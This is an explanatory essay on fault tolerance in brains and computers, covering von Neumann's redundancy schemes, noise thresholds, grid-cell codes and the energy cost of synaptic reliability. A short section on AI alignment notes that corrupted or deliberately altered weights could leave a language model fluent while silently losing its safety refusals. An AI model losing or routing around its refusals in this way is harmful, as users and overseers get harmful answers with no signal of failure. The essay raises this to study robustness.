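# What fault tolerance costs in brains, and what it implies for robust AI

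## Faults, noise and redundancy

Fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep doing its job while some of its parts fail. Human brains have a good deal of it. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex*, estimate that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, loses about 85,000 neurons a day, or roughly one every second. That adds up to 9.5% of the total between the ages of 18 and 93. The estimate comes from cell counts in the brains of 94 Danes of different ages, not from following the same people over time. Neuron counts also vary far more between individuals than between young and old, and one person may have 14.7 billion neocortical neurons while another has 32 billion. But even if the true rate of loss is several times lower, a healthy brain keeps working through thousands of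 neuron deaths a day without the person noticing.

Computer programs can be much more brittle. A computer stores both data and instructions as bits, and a bit flip changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Tom's Hardware's *Memory bit flips cause up to 15% of Firefox crashes* lists suspected causes ranging from heat and ageing chips to cosmic rays. The 15% estimate comes from Gabriele Svelto, an engineer at Mozilla, Firefox's developer. In one week of 2026, Firefox users sent in about 470,000 crash reports, and Svelto's detection method marked about 25,000 (5%) as possible bit flips. Svelto thinks the method misses at least half of the real cases, which would bring the share to 10%, or about 15% after leaving out crashes from exhausted memory. Machines with bad memory crash more often than others, so they account for a disproportionate share of the reports.

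Such a machine often has a single bad bit in its whole memory, and most of the time that bit does no harm. The program crashes when something important is stored there, such as an instruction or a pointer (a number that gives the address of other data). If a letter of text is stored there, the result is a typo. The machine is more fragile than a brain because more depends on any one part, even though its parts are more reliable. A memory cell works correctly nearly all the time, while many of the brain's connections fail more often than they succeed.

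Artificial neural networks borrow some of the brain's layout but run on computer hardware, and people increasingly rely on them to behave safely. Whether that behavior can survive damage, and what resources that would take, is a question about both brains and chips, so discussing it requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### Neurons, synapses and weights

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own as spikes, electrical pulses that each last about a thousandth of a second. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so the information lies in their timing and number. A synapse is the contact where one neuron's spike acts on another neuron. At most synapses, an arriving spike can release a small packet of chemical that pushes the receiving neuron slightly towards or away from firing. Synapses differ in strength, and much of learning consists of changing those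 strengths. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) ran simulations on an existing computer model of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, or more than a thousand synapses per neuron.

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with a loosely similar layout. Its units are small sums. Each unit takes numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from other units, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function $f$:

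$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

A weight plays roughly the role of a synapse's strength. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights. They determine what it does, and there is no separate list of facts or rules that a repairer could look up. Each weight is stored in memory as a short string of bits, so the same bit flips that crash a browser can also change a weight.

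### Three kinds of trouble

A fault is a part that fails or gives a wrong output, for a moment or for good. Engineers keep the fault apart from its consequences. In the vocabulary of Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a fault causes an error, meaning a wrong state somewhere inside the system, and a failure happens only when an error reaches the outside and the system's service goes wrong. Many errors never get that far. The bad memory bit that holds nothing important is a fault without a failure, and so, on most days, is a dead neuron. (Their notion of a fault is wider than a failing part, since it also takes in design mistakes and malicious acts.)

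The most common source of momentary faults in brains is noise, random variation that carries no information about what a signal stands for. When a spike arrives at a synapse between two large neurons of a certain type in the cortex, it releases a packet of signaling chemical about half the time in a laboratory dish and, by one estimate that Nolte and colleagues cite, about 10% of the time in the living brain. Each release involves only a few molecules, too few for their random motions to cancel out.

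What experimenters call noise can carry information, however. Suppose an experimenter shows an animal the same picture twice and a neuron responds differently. If the animal's eyes had moved slightly, the difference carries information about eye position, and calling it noise only means that the experimenter wasn't interested in eye position. *Identification of interacting neural populations*, a review of statistical methods for working out which groups of neurons interact, puts it as "Today's noise is tomorrow's signal". Failed release at a synapse is a safer example of noise than most, because its cause lies in the synapse itself.

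Permanent loss is simpler. A neuron dies or a chip burns out, and its output is gone for good unless something replaces it.

Altered stored values are the problem most specific to computers, although a synapse whose strength drifts is a fair biological counterpart. The affected part works perfectly but calculates with the wrong number. One flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 0.125, and the unit will then multiply by 0.125 until someone reloads the original. An alteration can also affect every weight at once, as when developers deliberately quantize a network, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and so rounding them all slightly.

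A remedy for one problem may do nothing for another. Averaging repeated measurements removes much of the noise, but repeating a calculation that contains an altered weight gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Random and targeted damage

The effect of damage depends on its pattern as well as its amount. Random damage hits parts regardless of their importance, while targeted damage concentrates on the parts that matter most for one function. Suppose a system has a thousand parts, ten of them vital. Five random losses will miss all ten about 95% of the time, but five losses among the ten will always hit a vital part. Someone who tests the system only with random losses may therefore greatly overestimate its fault tolerance.

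Neural circuits do seem to have this kind of unevenness. Mizusaki and O'Donnell (2021), in *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders*, call it "sloppiness", meaning that some properties of a circuit's components can vary widely with little effect on what the circuit does, while a small change in others disrupts it badly. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, a commentary on how differently built circuits can do the same work, also allows that certain elements may be indispensable however the rest are arranged.

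Damage can be targeted without anyone intending it. A blocked artery cuts off blood to one region of the brain but not the others, and if one ability depends mostly on that region, that ability suffers far more than the number of lost cells would suggest. People with access to a model's weights can also alter them deliberately, and that damage may be targeted too.

### Redundancy, degeneracy, overhead and graceful degradation

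Redundancy means having more parts than the task needs when every part works. A boat with two engines is redundant if either could bring it home. *Advancing System Performance with Redundancy* (2018) lists aircraft controllers, medical implants and computer servers as typical uses of duplicated or triplicated electronic modules. Whitacre's *Degeneracy* (2010) gives the biological example of pacemaker cells, many of which do the same job in producing a jellyfish's swimming rhythm or the human heartbeat.

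Redundancy also reduces noise. According to *Neural variability, or lack thereof*, synapses fail largely independently of one another, so a neuron that adds up input from many of them averages out most of the unreliability. A synapse with a one in ten chance of release usually releases nothing when a spike arrives. If a hundred such synapses respond independently to the same spike, they release about ten packets of neurotransmitter, give or take three, which gives the receiving neuron a usable signal.

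Degeneracy is the ability of different parts or arrangements to do the same job. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, gives the example of a boat with sails and oars. Bernard's example is a pair of model circuits for a rhythm in the digestive system of crabs and lobsters. The two circuits have very different synapses and ion channels (the pores that let electrical current into and out of a cell), yet they produce almost the same pattern of spikes. Mizusaki and O'Donnell, like many biologists, also call this redundancy. The distinction matters because degenerate parts and identical copies protect against different faults. A tank of bad fuel, for example, stops both engines of a twin-engine boat but doesn't affect oars.

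Overhead is the extra parts, energy or computation that a system uses, or the performance it gives up, for a given gain in reliability. A second engine, for example, costs money to buy, and its weight increases fuel use on every trip, even when the first engine runs perfectly.

How much redundancy improves reliability depends heavily on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose each of a boat's two engines fails on one trip in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both engines fail together on one trip in a million, so the second engine cuts the rate of total failure a thousandfold. But if one in ten of those failures comes from bad fuel, which stops both engines at once, the boat is adrift on about one trip in ten thousand. The second engine then cuts the rate only about tenfold, for the same overhead. Redundant parts failing together from one cause is called correlated failure,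 and a design that ignores it will be much less reliable than its designers expect.

Graceful degradation is performance that falls gradually as damage grows. In a hall lit by a hundred separately wired bulbs, each dead bulb makes the room 1% dimmer. If the same bulbs are wired in series, so that the current must pass through every one, the first failure darkens the hall. The separately wired hall degrades gracefully without any spare bulbs, so graceful degradation is not the same as redundancy. A system can also be redundant without degrading gracefully. If it has many identical spares, it may show no loss until the last one goes, and then stop.

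Engineers sometimes plan for states between full service and complete failure. Avižienis and colleagues say a system is in "degraded mode" when it has lost some functions but still offers others, for instance slow service or emergency service only.

### What counts as cheap

Judging how efficiently a system achieves reliability requires measuring both how much its failure rate fell and what resources that took. Brains use extra cells and the energy that cells and their spikes consume, while machines use extra memory and computation. Either kind of system may also lose some ability, as when a protected network does its ordinary work slightly worse than an unprotected one. This loss is easy to overlook because it isn't counted as resource use.

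Brains and computers have no common unit of resource use, so the fair comparison is how much more, proportionally, each uses with protection than without it. A method that adds 10% to a network's memory and cuts its wrong outputs a thousandfold is efficient, while one that doubles the computation to halve the wrong outputs is not.

Between those extremes, whether fault tolerance is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure would do. Avižienis and colleagues separate minor failures, whose harm is about as large as the benefit of normal service, from catastrophic ones, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater. Using a lot of resources to prevent a failure can be reasonable if it would be catastrophic, but foolish if it would be minor. They also warn against demanding more reliability than anyone can justify, and cite a planned replacement for the US air traffic control system. The first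 specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes, but the project still failed, at a cost of $1.5 billion.

### Aligned systems and corruption

An AI system is aligned if it uses its abilities in line with what people intend and value. It is hard to settle which people and which values, but researchers studying damage don't need to. They can test whether a damaged system still shows the behavior that its developers deliberately instilled and tested before release, such as refusing to help with a serious crime while still answering ordinary requests. This test doesn't show whether that behavior was the right one to instil.

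A language model first learns its general abilities from an enormous body of text. Its safety-trained behavior usually comes from later training, which shapes how it responds to people. Both are stored in the same weights, so a fault that changes the weights could in principle harm either or both.

Some combinations of damage to a system's abilities and its conduct are worse than others. If damage ruins everything, the output turns to gibberish and people stop using the system. If it harms some abilities but spares the conduct, the system is less useful and no more dangerous. The most worrying combination is a system that still writes fluent text and working code but no longer refuses what it should. When Firefox crashes, the program stops and its user knows at once that something went wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call this a halt. A model that has lost its refusals would keep running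 and give wrong service without an error message or any other signal, and a user who received a harmful answer might have no reason to complain.

A developer may run one set of weights on thousands of machines, which raises the stakes of an error in those weights. A flipped bit in one machine's memory affects only that machine's answers until it reloads the weights. If the master copy is corrupted, every machine gets the error, and having many copies gives no protection.

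An aligned system can therefore pass the test of corruption in two ways. Its safe behavior may persist despite the damage, or the damage may visibly stop the system before it does any harm. Avižienis and colleagues call a system that fails only by stopping "fail-halt". Stopping would be a good outcome for a chatbot, which would only be out of service for a while, but a worse one for a system flying an aircraft.

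## Building reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked whether an engineer could make a machine as durable as a brain in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He concluded that it was possible, but only in a way he considered impractical for the machines of his day. Claude Shannon (1958), the founder of information theory, later contrasted the brittle computers of the 1950s with durable brains in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*.

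Von Neumann's machines consist of gates, simple parts that take in a few yes-or-no signals and give out one. He assumed that each gate gives the wrong output with the same small probability *p* each time it operates, independently of the other gates and of its own past. Suppose a gate stores one bit by feeding its output back into itself. After *s* rounds the stored bit is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2*p*)^*s*. With *p* = 0.01, that is about 57% after 100 rounds. As the rounds continue, the probability approaches ½, where the output no longer depends on the input. Von Neumann called this state irrelevance. The same happens in any long calculation unless something keeps removing the errors.

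### Taking a vote

The obvious remedy is to run three copies of a calculation and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three copies each err independently with probability *p* = 0.01, their majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, more than thirty times less often than a single copy. But a gate has to count the votes, and if that gate also errs once in a hundred uses, the final answer is wrong about 1.03% of the time, slightly worse than a single copy. Adding a second vote to check the first only moves the problem, which Shannon compared to asking who will watch the watchman. Some gate always comes last, so a machine with a single output wire can never be more reliable than one gate.

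The vote is still useful, because it can stop errors from accumulating. Let *η* be the probability that each incoming signal is wrong. After a vote by a faulty gate, the new error probability is

$$\eta' = p + (1-2p)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

When voting gates err with probability *p* = 0.01, signals that start out 10% wrong become 3.7% wrong after one vote, 1.4% after two and 1.1% after three, then settle near 1.03%. With *p* = 0.2, the same signals become 22% wrong, then 27%, then 31%, and drift towards 50%. Repeated voting holds errors at a low, steady level only when *p* is below a threshold of 1/6. Above that, the gates add errors faster than voting removes them, and no number of votes of this kind will help.

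A working machine must also calculate between votes, and calculation makes errors more likely. If a gate fails with probability *p* and combines three different signals that are each wrong with probability *η*, its output can be wrong with probability up to *p* + 3*η*. Von Neumann therefore alternated calculating gates with voting gates and found that errors stay under control if *p* is below 0.0073. Parts that fail once in a hundred uses are too unreliable for this design, although he noted that extra rounds of voting would relax the limit.

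The design also needs an impractical number of gates. Each additional step requires three copies of everything before it, which triples the number of gates. Von Neumann didn't consider a calculation 160 steps deep excessive, but it would need about 2 × 10^76 times as many gates as the original. He estimated that this factor was somewhat larger than the number of electrons in the universe.

### Bundles of lines

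Von Neumann's second design, multiplexing, avoids both the tripling and the single last gate. It replaces each wire with a bundle of *n* lines carrying the same signal. If at least 93% of the lines are on, the bundle means yes. If at most 7% are on, it means no, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. A few faulty gates can't change the message because no single line matters much.

Each operation then has two stages. In the first, *n* gates work in parallel, each taking one line from each incoming bundle. If 5% of the lines in each of two bundles are wrong, up to about 10% of the outgoing lines may be wrong. The second stage restores the signal. In the simplest version, each new line takes the majority value of three lines picked at random from the degraded bundle, which with perfect gates would cut the share of wrong lines from 10% to 2.8%. Random picking matters because lines that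 descend from the same faulty gate are wrong together, so a vote among them can't correct the error.

Von Neumann worked out the numbers for NAND gates, which give "no" only when both inputs are "yes" and which suffice to build any logical machine. For these gates the restoring stage takes two layers, so each original gate becomes 3*n* gates. The scheme fails if *p* is 0.0107 or more, however large the bundles. For *p* = 0.005, the chance of a malfunction in one operation falls steeply as the bundles grow:

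| Lines per bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 6 × 10⁻²³ |

These are the recalculated values from Michael Godfrey's 2010 edition of the lectures. Von Neumann's own values were up to about five times lower, which makes little difference to the bundle size. Once the bundles are large, adding about 1,160 lines cuts the chance of a malfunction tenfold.

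He then applied the scheme to two cases. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. For the brain he assumed 10^13 basic parts (10^10 neurons, multiplied to allow for synapses and other units that might act on their own), ten operations per second in each, and one serious error in 10,000 years. This required bundles of about 23,000 lines, allowing for most of the parts being spares. Accepting a serious error every six months would reduce the figure only to 19,000. Nearly any demanding standard requires bundles of around 20,000 lines, or about 60,000 gates for every gate in the original design. Shannon took this to show that something like the scheme was "at least possible" as the basis of the brain's reliability.

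### Von Neumann's doubts

At that ratio, a brain with 10^13 parts would do the work of a flawless machine with about 170 million. If only whole neurons count as parts, the figure drops to about 170,000. Von Neumann thought redundancy on this scale was "not necessarily unreasonable" for the brain, judging by size alone, but he did not think the brain worked this way. He said his scheme followed a fixed plan of construction "too slavishly", whereas nervous systems seem more flexible. They mix all-or-nothing spikes with chemical signals and graded firing rates. They also appear to solve problems in far fewer successive steps than a computer would, perhaps about ten synapses from sense organ to muscle, so errors have less chance to build up. He called his whole treatment of error unsatisfactory and ad hoc.

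About ten years later, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann "was unhappy with his findings". To get acceptable reliability, von Neumann had needed neurons better than real ones and far too many of them at each stage. He had based his gates on a simplified model neuron that McCulloch had helped invent, and he asked McCulloch to take up the problem.

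McCulloch attributed much of the redundancy in von Neumann's design to gates with only two inputs, since real neurons have thousands. Suppose again that each neuron errs once in 200 operations and that a bundle may fail only once in a million. By McCulloch's account, von Neumann needed 5,000 neurons at each stage. If every neuron receives every line of each incoming bundle, ten are enough, although each neuron needs more wiring. But ten neurons that all calculate the same thing still do the work of one, and the useful work per neuron falls towards zero as the required reliability rises. McCulloch's colleagues Shmuel Winograd and Jack Cowan did better by spreading several calculations over the same group of neurons in coded form, which requires still more connections. No single neuron in their scheme has a fixed job, so it is hard to say what any one cell is for.

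### The threshold theorem

Later work turned von Neumann's constructions into a general theorem. Take a logical machine with *N* perfect gates. A machine of faulty gates can do the same job with a chance of error no greater than *ε*, using a number of gates that grows as

$$N \left(\log \frac{N}{\varepsilon}\right)^b$$

for some constant *b*, provided *p* is below a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on the size of the machine. (The answer must come out on a bundle, since a lone final gate would still err with probability *p*.)

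Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found the exact noise threshold for two-input NAND gates in formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to just one other gate. The threshold is an error probability of (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.0886, per gate. Formulas of noisy NAND gates can compute any logical function with bounded error below this threshold, but above it they can't reliably compute any function that depends on more than one input. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no other choice of two-input gates tolerates more noise in formulas, and conjectured the same for circuits in general.

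Gates with more inputs tolerate more noise. Hajek and Weller (1991) showed that von Neumann's 1/6 is the exact limit for three-input gates. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives the exact limit for every larger odd number of inputs. The limit is 23% for five inputs and about 48% for 1,001, close to the 50% at which a gate's output is pure chance. This supports McCulloch's complaint, since a cortical neuron with more than a thousand synapses is much closer to a 1,001-input gate than to a NAND gate. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends von Neumann's analysis to majority gates of any size and proves an analogous threshold for them.

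The overhead in the theorem grows slowly because it is logarithmic. If *b* = 1 and the allowed chance of error is one in a million, going from a million gates to a trillion raises the overhead per gate by only half. Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that a constant factor is enough for almost all logical functions. Some simple functions still require logarithmic overhead. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) proved this for parity, which is whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd.

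None of this limits the constant that multiplies the logarithm. In von Neumann's scheme, each tenfold cut in the chance of malfunction adds about 3,500 gates for every original gate. A designer who could tolerate one malfunction in 10^9 operations would still need tens of thousands of gates per original gate. According to Evans and Pippenger, the extra depth (number of successive steps) of a reliable formula grows slightly faster than the inverse of the distance from the threshold, so halving that distance more than doubles the extra depth.

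Much of this overhead arises because the gates that do the checking are as faulty as the gates they check. Error-correcting memory in ordinary computers has far less overhead, partly because reliable circuits do the correcting.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The most important assumption is that faults are independent. Larger bundles give no protection against a correlated failure, such as a drop in voltage that disturbs most of the lines at once. Von Neumann knew that real faults would depend on one another and on the state of the machine, but assumed independence for simplicity.

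The proofs that reach the exact thresholds also assume that every gate fails at exactly the stated rate, because they rely on errors cancelling one another. Unger (2010) pointed out that a manufacturer who can make only unreliable gates would then have to control their failure rate exactly. Von Neumann's original constructions are less sensitive to this assumption, since most of their calculations need only an upper limit on the error rate.

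Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, noted that von Neumann also had to assume his intricate connections were immune to error. Those connections can't fit into three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and longer wires are more likely to fail. Gács instead used a long row of identical simple machines, each connected only to its neighbors. The row repairs its own organization as well as its data, and its overhead is still only a power of a logarithm.

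In Gács's machines, as in von Neumann's, a faulty part recovers by the next step, but a dead neuron does not recover. In a multiplexed machine, a dead gate adds one wrong line to the bundle, which voting can outweigh. But dead gates accumulate, and without replacement the bundle would eventually have too many wrong lines for voting to correct.

### Noise in quantities

Voting works so well on yes-or-no signals because they have only two valid values, so a signal that is slightly off can return to exactly 0 or 1. A quantity such as the brightness of a light or an animal's position has no such set of values to return to. If *n* neurons each report the same quantity with independent random errors of typical size *σ*, their average has a typical error of *σ*/√*n*. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many neurons, whereas a hundred times as many voters would nearly eliminate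 errors in a yes-or-no signal. Averaging helps even less when neurons share some of their noise.

Von Neumann ran into this problem when he considered bundles of lines that represent a quantity by the fraction of lines that are on. With 20,000 lines, the error is about 1% per operation, and after a moderate number of operations the results would look more like random numbers than mathematics. As a compromise, he suggested a restoring stage with several stable levels instead of two, which would move a drifting quantity to the nearest level. This would keep quantities more stable but represent them less finely.

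Grid cells encode an animal's position in a way that resists noise much better than plain repetition. These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each fires when the animal is at any of many places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern, like the corners of tiles on a floor. Different groups of grid cells have patterns with different spacings. One group's activity shows where the animal is within a tile, but not which tile it is in. Combining the activity of several groups narrows the position down to one place.

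A simplified example shows how such a code reveals errors. Suppose an animal is somewhere on a corridor with positions 0 to 14, and three groups of cells repeat their activity every 3, 5 and 7 steps. At position 8 the groups signal 2, 3 and 1, the remainders when 8 is divided by 3, 5 and 7. If noise changes the last remainder to 2, the smallest position that fits all three is 23, which is beyond the end of the corridor, so the signal must contain an error. Two more groups with suitable spacings would make it possible to identify and correct the wrong remainder.

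Real grid cells signal position within a tile as a continuous value, called a phase, and noise shifts all the phases a little. The best decoder compares the phases with those expected at each possible position and picks the closest match. Noise has to shift many phases in a particular way before another position fits better. With enough spacings, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially, whereas averaging reduces error only in proportion to the square root of the number of neurons. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) similarly found that nested codes can reach a precision that grows exponentially with the number of noisy neurons.

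### Computing with a grid code

A code that protects a stored position doesn't necessarily protect a calculation, since the neurons that decode and correct it are noisy too. In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) showed how to protect the calculation as well. In their model, every neuron adds random noise of standard deviation *σ* to its output, and each synapse fails with probability *p*.

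They represent a number *x* by its phases for *M* different spacings λ₁, …, λ_M, whole numbers with no common factors:

$$\phi_j = \frac{x}{\lambda_j} \bmod 1$$

The decoder has one neuron for each value *x* might take, and gives each a score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \cos\left[2\pi\left(\frac{x}{\lambda_j} - \phi_j\right)\right]$$

A phase that agrees with *x* adds 1 to the score. Without noise, the right value scores *M*, while the phases for a wrong value mostly cancel out and leave a score of zero, give or take roughly √*M*. Noise lowers the right value's score, but with enough spacings that score is still clearly higher than the rest.

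The same machinery can calculate. Let 0 stand for false and some number *a* for true. Adding the phases of two inputs gives the code for 0, *a* or 2*a*, depending on how many of the inputs are true. Each of these sums has its own decoder neuron, and the one that matches best sends out a fresh code, for *a* if the sum was 2*a* and for 0 otherwise. This makes an AND gate. Each decoding discards the noise that built up before it, so only the noise added by the last neurons passes on. Zlokapa and colleagues simulated a small circuit of this design that multiplies two-bit numbers, and the number of neurons grew as their mathematics predicted.

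Their theorem is that a network of such neurons can carry out a logical formula of *N* gates, with a chance of error of at most *ε*, using a number of neurons that grows as *N* log(*N*/*ε*). This holds as long as *σ* and *p* are both below certain thresholds. The growth is as slow as in the digital case, but the constant again needs attention. The number of spacings needed for one reliable neuron is about

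$$M \approx e^{a\sigma^2}(1 + 2\sigma^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

where *a* is now a constant, at least 4π² (about 39) in their derivation. They take the noise in real neurons to be about *σ* = 0.5. At that level the formula calls for tens of thousands of spacings, and grid cells have only about ten.

The brain has between 1,000 and 10,000 copies of each grid pattern, and averaging *R* copies divides the variance of the noise by *R*. The grid code then removes most of the remaining noise. A final layer, built on Evans and Pippenger's method, handles the errors that are left as long as each neural NAND gate fails less than about 9% of the time.

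Zlokapa and colleagues found that a network with 10 spacings and 3,000 copies of each tolerates noise up to about *σ* = 1.4 and synaptic failure up to about *p* = 0.7, above their biological estimates of 0.5 for both. Threefold voting by the same kind of simple unit tolerates synaptic failure only up to *p* = 0.037 and can't cope with the noise in quantities. The network's higher tolerance requires 30,000 neurons to carry a single value, about the same scale as von Neumann's redundancy.

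Whether real neurons fall within the safe range depends on which measurements one uses. A failure rate of 0.5 fits synapses in a laboratory dish, but the estimate for the living brain that Nolte and colleagues cite implies a rate of about 0.9, above the limit of 0.7. Zlokapa and colleagues proved only that their own design works below that limit, and more copies or a better design might raise it.

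The result from Zlokapa and colleagues shows that codes like those in the brain are sufficient for reliable computation, not that brains compute this way. Grid cells represent an animal's location, and nobody has found them acting as logic gates. The decoder also needs carefully set connections and neurons that calculate sines and cosines. Zlokapa and colleagues say that fault-tolerant computation in the brain is uncertain without experimental tests. Their model lets synapses fail momentarily but assumes that synaptic strengths are always exactly right, so the theorem does not guarantee protection against altered weights.

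### A comparison with quantum computers

Engineers of quantum computers face a harder version of von Neumann's problem. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a blend of 0 and 1. Nobody can copy an unknown blend, and measuring it directly destroys it, so engineers can't take a simple vote among copies. They usually spread one protected qubit over several physical ones and use extra qubits to check whether neighbors agree, without revealing their states. With three physical qubits and two checks, the error is probably in the first qubit if only the first check fails, in the third if only the second fails, and in the middle one if both fail. As in von Neumann's designs, adding more parts reduces errors only if the parts fail less often than a threshold rate.

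Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction and biological error correction*, list matching roles in the two systems, without suggesting that the brain uses quantum effects. A group of physical qubits corresponds to groups of neurons, the protected information to something like a remembered position, and the checks to signals that a pattern of brain activity has strayed from its usual range.

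They also built a small model of each system. In the neural version, three groups of neurons each switch between high and low activity. Noise flips each group at a rate *γ*, and connections between the groups pull a lone dissenter back to the majority at a rate *κ*. In the long run, the average number of failed checks out of two is

$$\frac{4\gamma}{\kappa + 4\gamma}$$

The same formula describes the three-qubit code when correction runs continuously. If correction is ten times as fast as the flips, an average of 0.29 checks are failing at any time, and if it is a hundred times as fast, the average is 0.04. Correction at a limited speed never removes all the errors, because new ones arrive while old ones are being corrected. The neural model also has no separate part to count votes, since every group both votes and responds to the others.

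Whitehouse and colleagues assume independent noise and give no measured values for *γ* and *κ*, so they don't estimate how well a real circuit corrects itself. The matching formulas are also weak evidence about the brain, because they say any three two-state elements that pull one another towards the majority would give the same result.

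## What precise signals cost noisy neurons

Von Neumann counted the gates needed for reliability. Neurons also use energy for every signal. Physiologists have measured part of the energy a steadier signal requires, and how much precision animals lose when less energy is available.

### Where the noise comes from

Much of the noise enters at synapses. A synapse stores its signaling chemical in vesicles, tiny bubbles of membrane that each hold one packet. Three numbers describe how it responds to a spike: the number *n* of sites with a vesicle ready, the probability *p* that each site releases its vesicle, and the size *q* of the receiving neuron's response to one vesicle. If the sites act independently, the response has mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

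$$\mu = npq, \qquad \sigma^2 = np(1-p)q^2$$

Suppose a connection has five sites, each site releases half the time, and one vesicle shifts the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.2 millivolts. The average response is 0.5 millivolts, give or take 0.22, and about one spike in 32 has no effect at all. With a single site, every second spike fails. The size of the noise relative to the signal is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

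Increasing a vesicle's effect, *q*, strengthens a synapse without making its response steadier, because *q* cancels out of the ratio of noise to mean response. Only more release sites or a higher release probability will make the response steadier.

Ion channels also add noise, because heat opens and closes them at random. In a large cell, thousands of channels act at once and the noise averages out. A thin axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's spikes to other cells, has few channels, and each one changes the voltage more because a thin fiber has high electrical resistance. Below a certain width, a single sodium channel that opens by chance can set off a spike that no other neuron caused. According to *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, Faisal and colleagues put the lower limit for reliable axons at a diameter of 0.08 to 0.1 micrometers, which is about as thin as axons get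 in any species.

Thinner axons would save space and energy. The average cortical axon is 0.3 micrometers wide. An axon 0.1 micrometers wide has a ninth of the volume and a third of the membrane, so a spike needs about a third of the charge. Axons between the limit and about half a micrometer wide still work, but channel noise makes the timing of their spikes slightly irregular.

All this noise reaches a neuron's output because the neuron fires only when its voltage crosses a threshold. When the voltage is just below the threshold, a tiny fluctuation determines whether the neuron fires. Some cortical neurons are about as variable as a purely random process, while others are much steadier. If one of the more variable neurons fires nine spikes on average in response to a picture, its count on any one showing typically differs from that average by about three.

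### An energy budget for grey matter

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. Much of that energy goes to pumping out the sodium ions that most signals let into cells. A protein in the cell membrane pumps them out, using one molecule of ATP (the molecule that powers most work in cells) for every three ions.

Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, used measured ion flows to estimate where the energy for signaling in the cerebral cortex goes. Currents through receptors on the receiving side of synapses account for 50%, spikes for 21%, and holding neurons at their resting voltage for 20%. Releasing the transmitter takes 5% and recycling it 4%. A budget from 2001 had put spikes at 47% because it relied on measurements from the squid giant axon, where a spike lets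 in about four times as much sodium as it needs. In cortical neurons, a spike lets in only 24% more than it needs.

The proportions differ elsewhere in the brain. In the cerebellum, which has enormous numbers of tiny neurons, resting voltages take 54% of signaling energy.

These figures are calculated, and their total falls short of measured energy use. Howarth and colleagues estimate that the cortex uses 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, including an allowance for routine cell maintenance, while measurements in rats range from 33 to 50. They suggest the missing energy may go to maintenance, but *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a more recent review, notes that earlier budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, another review, attributes 80% of the brain's energy use to synapses, well above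 the 59% of signaling energy in the 2012 budget. All three agree that synapses use a large share of the energy.

### Why a synapse might do better to fail

Sending a spike down an axon uses energy even when the synapse at the end ignores it, but often less than transmission across the neuron's synapses does. Yuan, Huo and Fang (2018), in *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration*, use estimates of 1.2 × 10⁸ ATP molecules for a spike and 1.64 × 10⁵ for each vesicle released, so one spike uses as much ATP as about 730 vesicles. In a neuron with 4,000 output synapses of one release site each, a spike and its effects would use about 7.8 × 10⁸ ATP if every synapse responded. If half of them failed, the total would be 4.5 × 10⁸, or 42% less.

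Synaptic failures also lose information, but perhaps not much that matters. A cortical neuron receives input from thousands of synapses and fires only a few spikes a second, so its output can carry only a fraction of that input. William Levy and Robert Baxter argued in 2002 that the failures can therefore save energy by discarding information the neuron would have lost anyway. Yuan and colleagues take the most efficient release probability to be between 0.25 and 0.5. A synapse that fails half the time is at the top of that range, but the estimated 10% release probability in the living brain is below it.

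Saving on receptor currents can explain why synapses are weak, but not why they are unreliable. A synapse that always released a half-size packet would have no failures and much less noise, yet it would let in as much sodium on average as one that released a full packet half the time.

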